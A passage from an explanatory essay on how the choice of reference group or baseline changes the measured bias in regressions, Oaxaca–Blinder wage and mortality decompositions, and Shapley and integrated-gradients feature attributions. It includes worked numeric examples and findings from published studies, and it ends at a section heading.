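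The three résumé scores of model 1 are enough to show this. Suppose the lasso minimises

½ Σ (*m*<sub>g</sub> − *a* − *b*<sub>g</sub>)² + 0.2 Σ |*b*<sub>g</sub>|

where *a* is the intercept, which carries no penalty, and the reference group's *b* is zero.

| Reference group | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C | Apparent finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without shrinkage | 6.30 | 6.60 | 6.00 | All three groups differ |
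| A | 6.30 | 6.40 | 6.20 | All three groups differ |
| B | 6.35 | 6.35 | 6.20 | Only C differs, with a penalty |
| C | 6.25 | 6.40 | 6.25 | Only B differs, with a bonus |

The last three rows use the same data and penalty. The middle group, A, joins whichever group the researcher omitted, so the apparent bias changes from a disadvantage for C to an advantage for B.

Gertheiss and Tutz instead penalise the differences between all pairs of groups, so no group is treated specially. They applied this to rents in Munich to find out which of 25 districts really differ. Keeping a coefficient for every group in an ordinary lasso is less reliable. Kowal (2024), in *Facilitating heterogeneous effect estimation via statistically efficient categorical modifiers*, observes that the lasso then tends to select a reference group anyway.

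Bayesian regression has a similar problem. It combines the data with a prior, which describes the values considered plausible beforehand, and a prior centred on zero shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Kowal and Lee (2026) show in *Priors and parameterizations for Bayesian regression with categorical variables and interactions* how this affects comparisons under dummy coding. If the coefficients have independent priors with variance *λ*², the gap between any group and the reference group also has prior variance *λ*², but the gap between any two other groups has prior variance 2*λ*². If White is the reference group, the prior therefore implies larger expected differences between Black and Asian applicants than between either group and White applicants.

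Kowal and Lee accept shrinkage towards a reference group when that group is a control condition and the other groups are treatments. A researcher who doubts that labels matter could reasonably shrink results towards those from an unlabelled prompt. Shrinking women's results towards men's is harder to defend, because it makes a gender gap look smaller in a study meant to measure it.

### Shrinking towards the average instead

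Kowal's alternative is to use abundance-based constraints. They require the coefficients to average zero when each group counts in proportion to its share of the sample:

Σ *p*<sub>g</sub>*b*<sub>g</sub> = 0

where *p*<sub>g</sub> is the share of group *g*. This is weighted effect coding, which Kowal extends to interactions and combines with shrinkage. Shrinking a coefficient now pulls the group towards the overall average.

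Kowal's example relates the reading scores of children in North Carolina to the racial isolation of their neighbourhoods. Without interactions, the coefficient for isolation was −0.036. Letting it differ by the mother's race, with White as the reference group, changed the main coefficient to −0.022 and raised its standard error from 0.007 to 0.011. The main coefficient now described only the White children, and the coefficient for Black children was −0.052, so the change did not mean that the effect of isolation had weakened.

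With abundance-based constraints, the main coefficient is the average over the three groups in the data, weighted by their shares (58.7% White, 35.1% Black and 6.2% Hispanic). It was −0.030 (standard error 0.007). Kowal proves that adding interactions leaves such coefficients unchanged under certain conditions, such as when isolation varies equally within each group. That condition held only roughly here, so adding interactions changed the coefficient from −0.036 to −0.030.

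Kowal and Lee later applied the method to speech recognition systems from Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. They analysed the average share of words the systems got wrong in 8,817 recordings. With White and male as the reference groups, adding interactions weakened the apparent effects of age and recording length, which now described only White men. With abundance-based constraints, the main effects barely changed, and errors were more common for older, Black and male speakers and in shorter recordings.

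The results also depended on factors other than the baseline. Many recordings came from the same people, and when Kowal and Lee accounted for the 124 individual speakers, the age effect disappeared, but the higher error rates for Black and male speakers remained.

In simulations with 200 observations, Kowal and Lee compared dummy coding with two versions of their method. Dummy coding estimated the group averages less accurately than both versions in five of the six cases in their table, although they write that it did so in every case. Its largest problem was that its 95% intervals contained the true average too rarely. When all 15 groups differed, they did so only 83% of the time, against 89% and 92% for the two versions of the new method. Ordinary regression without shrinkage reached 95%, and it was the most accurate method when there were five groups and all of them differed.

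An average weighted by group size still favors large groups. For two groups with sample shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> and a gap of *δ*, the coefficients are *p*<sub>2</sub>*δ* and −*p*<sub>1</sub>*δ*. If the larger group makes up 90% of the sample and scores 1 point higher, it is 0.1 above the baseline and the minority is 0.9 below it. The majority therefore looks almost as normal as it would if it were the reference group.

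In tests of language models, the weights may mean even less, because the tester decides how many prompts each group gets. Using the same number of prompts for each group avoids this problem and makes weighted and unweighted effect coding the same.

### Showing uncertainty for every group

Tables that compare each group with a reference group usually lack the standard errors needed to compare the other groups with each other, as Johfre and Freese warned. *Using Quasi-variance to Communicate Sociological Results from Statistical Models* (Gayle and Lambert, 2007) describes a solution by the statistician David Firth.

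Their example uses census records of about 1.1 million people in England to predict good health by region, with the North East as the reference. The coefficient was 0.09 for the North West (95% interval 0.07 to 0.11) and 0.12 for Yorkshire and Humberside (0.10 to 0.14). These two regions differ significantly from each other (*p* = 0.0014), though a reader might conclude otherwise because the intervals overlap.

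Both coefficients contain the same random error from the North East's result, which cancels out when a reader subtracts one from the other. The correct variance of the difference is

var(*b*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>) = var(*b*<sub>1</sub>) + var(*b*<sub>2</sub>) − 2 cov(*b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub>)

where the covariance, cov, measures the error they share. It gives a standard error of 0.0083. Ignoring the covariance gives 0.0148, which is large enough to hide the difference. Published tables rarely include covariances, because a table with many groups would need a great many of them.

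Firth's method gives each group, including the reference group, a single number called a quasi-variance. The researcher chooses these numbers so that, for any two groups,

var(*b*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>) ≈ *q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>2</sub>

For the North West and Yorkshire, the quasi-variances are 0.0000294 and 0.0000400. The square root of their sum is 0.0083, the same result as the full calculation gives. Firth and De Menezes (2004), in *Quasi-variances*, show that the approach works for many other statistical models.

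Quasi-variances help most when the reference group is small. In another of Gayle and Lambert's examples, with synthetic data on women's employment, the reference group of 18- to 20-year-olds contained only 13 women. None of the older age groups differed significantly from it, so age seemed not to matter. But the uncertainty about those 13 women had hidden a significant difference between women aged 21 to 25 and women aged 26 to 30 (*p* = 0.026). A language-model audit could miss differences in the same way if it compared thousands of labelled answers with a few unlabelled ones.

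A reader who has quasi-variances for two models can also redo a comparison like the one for group C with any reference group. If the models' errors are independent, the variance of the difference of differences is the sum of four quasi-variances, two from each model. If both models scored the same résumés, their errors are probably related, so the researcher should instead calculate the difference between the models' scores on each résumé and analyze those differences.

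## Splitting a gap between groups into explained and unexplained parts

An audit with matched résumés keeps the candidates' qualifications the same, so a gap must come from how the model treats the groups. In records of real decisions, the qualifications can differ too. If a model rates the men who applied for a job above the women, the men may have had more experience, the model may have given them more credit for the same experience, or both, as is often the case.

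Economists use the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition to divide the gap between two groups' averages into an explained part, which comes from their different characteristics, and an unexplained part, which comes from different treatment of the same characteristics. Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published the method in 1973 in studies of wages, and the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa had introduced a similar one in 1955. The calculation uses one group's treatment as the baseline, and switching to the other group's treatment can reverse the sign of either part.

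### Two ways to split one gap

Take two groups, H and K, and one characteristic, *x*. A separate regression for each group gives it a scoring rule, *a*<sub>H</sub> + *b*<sub>H</sub>*x* for H and *a*<sub>K</sub> + *b*<sub>K</sub>*x* for K. If *x*<sub>H</sub> and *x*<sub>K</sub> are the groups' average characteristics, the gap between their average scores is

gap = (*a*<sub>H</sub> + *b*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub>) − (*a*<sub>K</sub> + *b*<sub>K</sub>*x*<sub>K</sub>)

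One version of the decomposition asks what K's members would score under H's rule. On average, that is *a*<sub>H</sub> + *b*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>K</sub>. Adding and subtracting it gives

gap = *b*<sub>H</sub>(*x*<sub>H</sub> − *x*<sub>K</sub>) + [(*a*<sub>H</sub> − *a*<sub>K</sub>) + (*b*<sub>H</sub> − *b*<sub>K</sub>)*x*<sub>K</sub>]

The first term is the explained part, which compares the two groups under H's rule. The square brackets hold the unexplained part, which compares the two rules for the average member of K.

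The other version asks what H's members would score under K's rule, *a*<sub>K</sub> + *b*<sub>K</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub>. The same steps give

gap = *b*<sub>K</sub>(*x*<sub>H</sub> − *x*<sub>K</sub>) + [(*a*<sub>H</sub> − *a*<sub>K</sub>) + (*b*<sub>H</sub> − *b*<sub>K</sub>)*x*<sub>H</sub>]

With several characteristics, each product becomes a sum of products, one for each characteristic. Both versions add up to the same gap, but they usually divide it differently between the explained and unexplained parts. Oaxaca (2009), in *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions*, calls this the index number problem.

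With one characteristic, the two explained parts differ by (*b*<sub>H</sub> − *b*<sub>K</sub>)(*x*<sub>H</sub> − *x*<sub>K</sub>), so the versions agree only if the groups have the same slope or the same average. *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* (Jann, 2008) describes a threefold version that reports this product separately, as an interaction.

### Two rules that cross

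Suppose a model scores members of group H as 4 + *e* and members of group K as 5.5 + 0.5*e*, where *e* is years of experience. H averages four years and K averages two, so the average scores are 8 and 6.5, a gap of 1.5.

With H's coefficients, two extra years explain 2 points, which is more than the whole 1.5-point gap, so the unexplained part is −0.5. K's members average 6.5 but would average only 6 with H's coefficients, so the model seems to favour K.

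With K's coefficients, the same two years explain only 1 point, and the unexplained part is +0.5. H's members average 8 but would average 7.5 under K's rule, so the model now seems to favour H.

| Years of experience | H's rule | K's rule | H minus K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| 2 (K's average) | 6 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 (H's average) | 8 | 7.5 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 |

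The table shows that both results are correct. The rules cross at three years of experience, and the model favours K below that point and H above it. The decomposition with H's coefficients measures the difference between the rules at K's average experience, and the one with K's coefficients measures it at H's average. The sign therefore reverses because of a real interaction between group and experience.

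This also holds for rules that are not straight lines. Flachaire and Picard (2025) show in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* that when one group's rule is the reference, the unexplained part is the average difference between the two rules among members of the other group. The two averages, one for each choice of reference, are counterparts of the effects of a treatment on the treated and on the untreated in medical trials.

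Someone testing a language model can avoid the regression by running every résumé under both labels, but they still have to choose the résumés. With this invented model, an audit using résumés with two years of experience would find a bias towards K, and one using résumés with four years would find an equal bias towards H.

### Reversals in hospital data

In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) looked for reversals in the records of 3,429 intensive-care patients. They decomposed the gap between men's and women's in-hospital death rates using age, type of intensive-care unit, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and urine output.

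They repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients. Some were medically meaningful, such as people with a fever, and 100 were random samples of 30% or 50% of the patients. For each subset, they fitted five kinds of model and calculated both versions of the decomposition. The most complex model was TabPFN, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) trained to make predictions from tables of data. The next table shows how many subsets had a change of sign in the explained part, the unexplained part or both.

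| Model | Subsets with a reversal, out of 139 | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 62 | 10 |
| Small neural network | 62 | 17 |
| TabPFN | 76 | 19 |

Even the last column probably overstates the number of reliable reversals. Quintero and colleagues call a reversal significant if at least one of the two estimates differs significantly from zero, so one could be clearly positive and the other negative only because of noise. The random samples also overlap, so the 27 reversals for linear regression are not independent findings.

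More complex models produced more reversals here, but they don't always. In US census data, Quintero and colleagues compared incomes by race, sex or country of birth across 217 combinations of a group with a state or industry. Linear regression produced 35 reversals, 11 of them significant, and the more complex decision-tree model produced 29.

One of the two significant reversals for linear regression came from 816 patients whose heart rates were between the 50th and 75th percentiles. Men in this subset were 3.5 percentage points more likely to die than women.

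| Reference | Explained part | Unexplained part | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's coefficients | +0.021 | +0.014 | 0.035 |
| Men's coefficients | −0.007 | +0.042 | 0.035 |

With women's coefficients, men's condition on admission accounts for more than half of their higher death rate. With men's coefficients, the same condition predicts a slightly lower death rate for men than for women. A hospital that saw only one of these results might look at why men arrive in worse health if it was the first, or at how it treats them if it was the second.

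Much of the difference comes from age. The men were 3.9 years older on average, and each year added about 0.39 percentage points to the predicted risk for women but almost nothing for men. Age therefore explains about 1.5 points of the gap with women's coefficients and almost none with men's. Temperature lowers the explained part of the gap with men's coefficients, because the men were slightly warmer and a higher temperature went with a lower risk of death among men.

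Neither the −0.007 nor the total gap is significantly different from zero, which weakens this example. The explained part also stays positive under both references when XGBoost, the neural network or TabPFN replaces linear regression, so for these patients the choice of model matters as much as the choice of reference.

### When a reversal happens

With a single characteristic, the explained part changes sign only if the two groups' slopes have opposite signs, for example if experience raises scores in one group and lowers them in the other. With several characteristics, the explained part changes sign only if their contributions add up to a positive total under one group's coefficients and a negative total under the other's.

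For one characteristic, the unexplained part changes sign when the rules cross somewhere between the two groups' averages. Quintero and colleagues give the general condition, which is that *a*<sub>K</sub> − *a*<sub>H</sub> lies between

Σ (*b*<sub>H</sub> − *b*<sub>K</sub>)*x*<sub>K</sub> and Σ (*b*<sub>H</sub> − *b*<sub>K</sub>)*x*<sub>H</sub>

where the sums run over all the characteristics. In the two-rule example, 1.5 lies between 1 and 2. That example has no sampling error and the rules are exactly right, so neither more data nor a better model would remove the reversal.

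Quintero and colleagues also prove that the explained part reverses in exactly half of all possible cases, if every combination of coefficients within a fixed range counts equally. They rescale each characteristic so that K's average is 0 and H's is 1. The explained part is then the sum of H's slopes under one reference and the sum of K's slopes under the other. If each slope is equally likely to be positive or negative, so is each sum, and two independent sums have opposite signs half the time. The share of cases in which the unexplained part reverses approaches half as the number of characteristics grows, and it passes 40% with a modest number.

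In real data, a risk factor that raises men's mortality usually raises women's too, so the explained part usually has the same sign whichever group's coefficients are used. With linear regression, it reversed in 11 of the 139 hospital subsets, or 8%. The reversal rate of one half under random coefficients therefore shows that reversals don't require unusual coefficients, but it doesn't predict how often they occur in practice.

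The unexplained part also keeps its sign when the baseline changes if the intercepts and slopes favour the same group. In wage data, this happens when the group with the higher starting pay also gets bigger rises for experience. Quintero and colleagues found this pattern in 182 of 400 census comparisons but in none of the hospital subsets.

### Is one group underpaid or the other overpaid?

The choice of reference also affects what the unexplained part means, even when its sign and size stay the same. Suppose the rules are 5 + *e* for H and 4 + *e* for K, with average experience still at four and two years. The gap is 3 points, of which 2 are explained and 1 is unexplained whichever rule is the reference. K's members score a point too low if H's rule is right, while H's members score a point too high if K's rule is right.

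Oaxaca (2007), in *The challenge of measuring labor market discrimination against women*, makes the same point about wages. Using men's coefficients as the norm implies that men are paid correctly and women are underpaid, while using women's coefficients implies that women are paid correctly and men are overpaid. Researchers often choose men's coefficients because the aim is to bring women's treatment up to men's.

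A third possibility is a norm that matches neither group. The unexplained part then splits into two:

favouritism towards H = H's actual average − H's average under the norm

discrimination against K = K's average under the norm − K's actual average

With the parallel rules, a norm of 4.5 + *e* gives half a point of each. Deciding whether the norm should be 4, 4.5 or 5 + *e* requires evidence from outside the scores, such as the nameless exams in the experiment by Feld and colleagues.

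Under the crossing rules, members of H and K each score half a point higher on average under their own group's rule than under the other's. Taking either group's rule as the norm therefore makes the other group look favoured by half a point.

*Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010) shows how much the choice of norm can change the unexplained part of a wage gap. In US survey data for 2000, men's average log wage was 0.233 higher than women's. The unexplained part was 0.036 (about 4% in wages) and not statistically significant with men's coefficients as the norm, but 0.092 (about 10%) and significant with coefficients from a regression on both sexes together. Depending on the norm, an analyst could therefore report either a substantial pay gap between men and women with the same characteristics or no clear evidence of one.

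### A norm between the two groups

Economists have proposed several norms that combine the two rules. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists equal weights, weights based on group size and the coefficients of a pooled regression, which is a single regression on both groups. Flachaire and Picard show that all of these belong to one family,

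norm = *w* × (H's rule) + (1 − *w*) × (K's rule)

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. It can be the same for everyone or vary with people's characteristics. In the crossing example, a constant *w* gives an unexplained part of 0.5 − *w*.

| Norm | *w* | Unexplained part |
|---|---|---|
| K's rule | 0 | +0.5 |
| Group shares, with H 30% of the sample | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0 |
| Group shares, with H 70% of the sample | 0.7 | −0.2 |
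| H's rule | 1 | −0.5 |

A compromise baseline can therefore give a positive, negative or zero result. If it weights the groups by their shares of the sample, recruiting more members of H into the study would be enough to reverse the sign, even if the model scored everyone as before.

Equal weights give the same answer as averaging the two versions of the decomposition. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, would also give this answer. Quintero and colleagues object that the average hides the disagreement between the versions. An average of zero could come from two identical rules or from results of −0.5 and +0.5. In the heart-rate subset, the average explained part is +0.007, but one version was three times as large and the other was negative.

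The pooled regression has a better theoretical basis, at least for wages. In *Employers' Discriminatory Behavior and the Estimation of Wage Discrimination*, Neumark (1988) showed that each of the original versions follows from a particular assumption about employers' discriminatory tastes, and derived an alternative from a different assumption. Oaxaca and Michael Ransom also developed the pooled approach, whose coefficients are meant to approximate the pay rule in a market without discrimination. Quintero and colleagues point out that other fields may have no equivalent. In a comparison of two hospitals, it is hard to say what a "non-discriminatory" death rate would be.

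Flachaire and Picard see a practical advantage in Neumark's norm. In their general form of it, *w* is the share of people with given characteristics who belong to H. If hardly anyone in K has ten years of experience, the norm at ten years is close to H's rule, so the researcher doesn't have to guess how K's rule would score such people, as they would in a decomposition that uses K's rule for everyone.

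But pooling can also hide unequal treatment. Jann explains that if a pooled regression leaves out group membership, the other coefficients absorb some of its effect. In the earlier example with parallel rules, each extra year of experience is worth 1 point. If the groups are the same size and experience has a variance of 1 within each group, the pooled regression estimates 1.25 points per year, because the group with more experience also gets an extra point for being H. The explained part rises from 2 to 2.5, and the unexplained part falls from 1 to 0.5.

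Jann's remedy is to add an indicator for group membership to the pooled regression. In this example, that brings both the value of a year and the unexplained part back to 1. Fortin and colleagues also prefer this approach, but note that it assumes the indicator removes every effect of group membership from the other coefficients. The indicator can't do that when the rules cross. In the crossing example, with equal group sizes and equal variances, its coefficient is zero. The regression would show no difference between the groups, although the model treats them differently at every level of experience except three years.

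### Reporting both versions

Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting the decomposition twice, once with each group as the reference. This takes little extra work and shows whether the result changes sign. A reader who sees both −0.5 and +0.5 at least knows that the simple claim "the model favours H" is wrong. Many published studies report only one version without saying why.

Flachaire and Picard put more emphasis on choosing the reference for a substantive reason, and sometimes there is one. If a company plans to move K's members onto H's pay scale, the version with H's coefficients shows what will happen to them, and the other version is irrelevant to the decision. In the crossing example, they would lose half a point on average. Without such a planned change, or a good argument for a particular norm, reporting both versions is safer.

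Two versions are still not enough to show how much each characteristic contributes to the unexplained part, because the contribution of a categorical characteristic, such as type of degree, also depends on which category the regression omits. In his 2009 notes, Oaxaca decomposes a gap of 26.6 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm, roughly percentages) between the salaries of male and female professors in the United States. The unexplained part is 9.0 log points whichever category he omits. But the amount due to degree type is −19.3 log points when he omits "no advanced degree" and −1.1 when he omits "PhD", and the intercept offsets the difference.

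This choice can also reverse a sign. In the wage data that Fortin and colleagues analysed, differences in how industries pay men and women contributed −0.092 to the unexplained part when they omitted the sector that includes construction and transport, and +0.014 when they instead omitted education, health and public administration. Only the negative figure was statistically significant.

Some economists avoid this problem with effect coding. Fortin and colleagues are unconvinced, because its zero point is an average that may have no simple meaning and can change between samples. They prefer to keep a familiar category as the baseline, such as high-school graduates, that other studies also use.

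## Baselines in feature attribution

Feature attribution divides the gap between one person's result and a baseline among the model's inputs, much as the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition divides the gap between two groups' averages. A bank might use it to tell a rejected applicant how much her income and debts counted against her, and an auditor might use it to find out how much her gender did. Changing the baseline can change the sign of the amount attributed to any of these inputs.

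### Dividing up a single prediction

We write *f* for the model, *x* for the input and *r* for the baseline. Both *x* and *r* are complete lists of features, so *x*<sub>1</sub> might be the applicant's income and *r*<sub>1</sub> the income in the baseline. Two popular methods turn the baseline into the input and record how the model's output changes along the way.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, define baseline Shapley values, which switch one feature at a time from its baseline value to its input value. The effect of a switch can depend on which features have already switched, so the method averages over every possible order. With two features there are two orders, and the attribution of the first feature is

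*φ*<sub>1</sub> = ½[*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>) − *f*(*r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>)] + ½[*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) − *f*(*r*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>)]

With *n* features, let *v*(*S*) be the output when the features in the set *S* have their input values and the rest have their baseline values. Then

*φ*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)]

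where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out feature *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in it. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* switch before *i*.

Integrated gradients instead change all the features together, in tiny steps along a straight line. A fraction *α* of the way along, the model's input is *r* + *α*(*x* − *r*). The gradient ∂*f*/∂*x*<sub>i</sub> is the rate at which the output changes with feature *i* at that point. In a step of size d*α*, feature *i* moves by (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *r*<sub>i</sub>)d*α*, so it contributes that distance times the gradient. Adding up the steps gives

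IG<sub>i</sub> = (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *r*<sub>i</sub>) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> [∂*f*/∂*x*<sub>i</sub> at *r* + *α*(*x* − *r*)] d*α*

Both methods split the same total. In any order of switches, the output starts at *f*(*r*) and ends at *f*(*x*), so the individual changes add up to the difference, and so do their averages. With integrated gradients, the features' contributions to each small step add up to the change in output (the chain rule), so over the whole line they also add up to the difference:

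*φ*<sub>1</sub> + *φ*<sub>2</sub> + … + *φ*<sub>n</sub> = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r*)

The baseline therefore fixes the total that either method divides among the features. If an applicant scores 8, the attributions must add up to +2 with a baseline that scores 6 and to −1 with a baseline that scores 9.

### One gender feature, three baselines

For example, a model might score applicants as *c* − 2*g*, where *g* is 0 for men and 1 for women and *c* stands for everything else. The gradient for gender is −2 everywhere, so both methods give gender an attribution of −2 times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's.

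| Baseline value of *g* | Attribution for a man | Attribution for a woman | Woman minus man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −1 | −2 |

With a baseline of 0, being a woman subtracts two points and being a man has no effect. With a baseline of 1, being a man adds two points and being a woman has no effect. The last column is the same with both baselines, as it was for the invented résumé scores.

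Software often uses a baseline of zero for every feature by default, so the attributions can depend on how the data is coded. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show this with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 if men are coded as 1. The two versions make identical predictions, but the zero baseline represents a man in the first and a woman in the second.

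Using the average of the data as the baseline solves that problem, because the average changes with the coding, but it brings back the question of how to weight the groups. If 80% of the applicants are men, the average of *g* is 0.2, so men get +0.4 and women get −1.6, which again makes the majority look nearly normal.

Coding can also change the results in less obvious ways. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested SHAP, a widely used package for Shapley values, on models trained with US census data. For one person, sorting ages into 12 ranges moved age from the most important feature to the fifth, although the model was unchanged. They suggest that an exact age may be unusual in the data while a broad range is common, so the person differs less from the baselines. When they merged White people with either Asian or Black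 people into one category, the importance of race could fall almost to zero. A lender could recode features in these ways to hide discrimination.

### When the effect of group depends on experience

A linear model is easier to handle because gender has the same effect on everyone. But in the earlier scoring rule, where H scores 4 + *e* and K scores 5.5 + 0.5*e*, the effect of group depends on experience. The next table compares an H candidate with four years of experience, who scores 8, with three possible members of K.

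| Baseline | Baseline score | Total to explain | Due to group | Due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, no experience | 5.5 | +2.5 | −0.5 | +3.0 |
| K, two years | 6.5 | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| K, four years | 7.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

Belonging to H hurts the candidate, makes no difference, or helps, depending on the experience of the person in the baseline. All three baselines belong to the same group, so an audit that reported only "baseline: group K" would omit the baseline person's experience, which determines the sign of the attribution.

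This happens because the Shapley calculation averages the effect of switching group before experience and the effect of switching it after. At *e* years, H's score minus K's is −1.5 + 0.5*e*. The first effect is measured at the baseline's level of experience and the second at the candidate's. For the baseline with no experience, the effects are −1.5 and +0.5, which average −0.5. For the baseline with two years, they are −0.5 and +0.5, which average 0.

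Integrated gradients give the same three answers. They average the difference between H and K over every level of experience between the baseline and the candidate. Because that difference is linear in *e*, its average equals the average of its values at the two endpoints, which is the Shapley answer.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues prove in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) that the two methods agree whenever a model only adds up separate effects and simple products of different features. The rule for H and K meets this condition because its only product is group times experience. The methods can disagree for other interactions. For *x*<sub>1</sub> × *x*<sub>2</sub>², with both features going from 0 to 1, the Shapley attributions are ½ and ½, while integrated gradients give ⅓ and ⅔. Integrated gradients also need a model that changes smoothly,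 which rules out decision trees. Between K and H, they evaluate the model on candidates who are half in one group and half in the other.

### What stands in for a missing feature?

In much of the literature, the baseline is meant to represent a feature's absence, so that the attribution measures what the feature adds. But most models can't take an input with a feature missing, so some value has to replace it, and every replacement so far has a problem.

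A baseline of zero, or a black image, is simple and can look like an absence of information. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, cite advice from the inventors of integrated gradients that the baseline should have a score near zero, so that the attributions account for nearly all of the output. But zero is often a meaningful value. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a medical model and a patient whose blood sugar is 0. That level would be fatal, yet it gets no attribution against a zero baseline, because the difference between the input and the baseline, *x*<sub>i</sub> − *r*<sub>i</sub>, is 0. For the same reason, a black baseline gives no attribution to the black parts of a killer whale, and a baseline of any other single colour gives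 none to the parts of an image in that colour.

Setting each baseline pixel as far as possible from its real value in the picture ensures that no pixel matches the baseline. But the baseline then contains a great deal of information about the picture, so it no longer represents the absence of information.

A mean baseline is usually closer to real data than a zero baseline. Chen and colleagues consider it reasonable for linear models but less so for other models. The mean of a gender feature may be half male and half female, a value that never appears in the training data, and the mean of a large collection of photographs is a grey rectangle. A mean baseline also gives too little credit to parts of a picture that resemble it.

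The baseline can also be a blurred copy of the image or random noise. Blurring matches the everyday idea of missing detail, and Fong and Vedaldi argued for it as a natural way to delete part of a picture. A blurred baseline gives more attribution to edges and texture, because a pixel that looks like its neighbours barely changes when the picture is blurred. Noise avoids this, but some random pixels will happen to match those in the image, and those image pixels get almost no attribution.

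In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue that a baseline should be neutral to the model. If the model sorts inputs into two classes, it should give the baseline a 50% chance of belonging to each. The baseline should also resemble the training data and be the closest such point to the input being explained. They care about the signs of attributions because a doctor may need to know whether a larger value of a measurement points towards disease.

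In their experiments, a baseline that met all three conditions gave only positive attributions, while distant baselines gave both positive and negative ones. This follows largely from the geometry, although they take it as evidence that the closer baseline is more reliable. The shortest path from the decision boundary to the input moves every feature in the direction that raises the score, so no feature can receive a negative attribution. They also tested only integrated gradients, on artificial data.

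A more serious drawback for bias tests is that the rule can hide a penalty. Suppose a model adds one point per year of experience, subtracts two points for women and accepts anyone who scores at least 1. A woman with four years of experience scores 2. The nearest borderline applicant is another woman, with three years. With that applicant as the baseline, experience gets +1 and gender gets 0, even though the model subtracted two points from the first woman's score because of her gender.

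A borderline score doesn't identify a single baseline either. Liu and colleagues use the function *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3, so all three are equally neutral. Their remedy builds a set of baselines by mixing the input's features with default values, which someone still has to choose.

### Many baselines, or one chosen for the question

If no single input can represent absence, an alternative is to use a background distribution, which is a set of baseline inputs, often drawn from the training data. The final attribution is the average over all of them. Chen and colleagues prefer this to a fixed baseline. Comparing an input with the ordinary range of cases avoids the blind spot of any single baseline.

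Averaging attributions over many baselines can hide large values with opposite signs. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) studied a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. For a prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3. Yet in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual baselines, the hour had the largest attribution of any feature. Its attribution was strongly positive when compared with some hours and strongly negative when compared with others.

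Merrick and Taly found the same in a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The person they examined had a lot of education but a low predicted chance of earning that much. They sorted the baselines into five clusters by the attributions each one produced.

| Baselines | Share of the data | Average prediction | Attribution for education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 |
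| Cluster 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Cluster 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 |
| Cluster 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | +0.08 |
| Cluster 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 |
| All the data | 100% | 0.24 | −0.01 |

The sign reverses even though the model, the person and the method are all fixed. Sampling error can't explain the reversal, since the widest 95% interval in the analysis was about ±0.01. Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that education hardly mattered.

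Small backgrounds also add noise. With 100 baselines for the bicycle model, the 95% interval for the hour ran from −36 to 15, too wide to determine even the sign. With the full test set, it ran from 0.0 to 5.1.

The choice of distribution matters too. In the income example, the seemingly impartial method of drawing each feature evenly from its whole range put nearly the entire attribution (−0.79) on capital gains, because it filled the background with people who had capital gains. The person being explained had none, and neither did more than 90% of the people in the data.

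Merrick and Taly conclude that looking for an input without information is pointless. People who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened *rather than another*, so the baseline should be that alternative. An explanation of a B+ should compare the student's essay with essays that got an A−, not with every essay in the class. In their lending example, a rejected applicant had a predicted default risk of 0.28. With all applicants as the baseline (average risk 0.14), credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. With only accepted applicants as the baseline (average risk 0.05), their attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution both times, at 0.10 and 0.11.

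I find this the most convincing position for bias testing, but it gives a lot of power to whoever asks the question.

If a bank explains a woman's rejection by comparing her only with accepted women, gender will have an attribution of exactly zero, however the model uses it. Comparing her with accepted men who have similar finances would reveal any penalty for being a woman.

### Why tests have not found a winner

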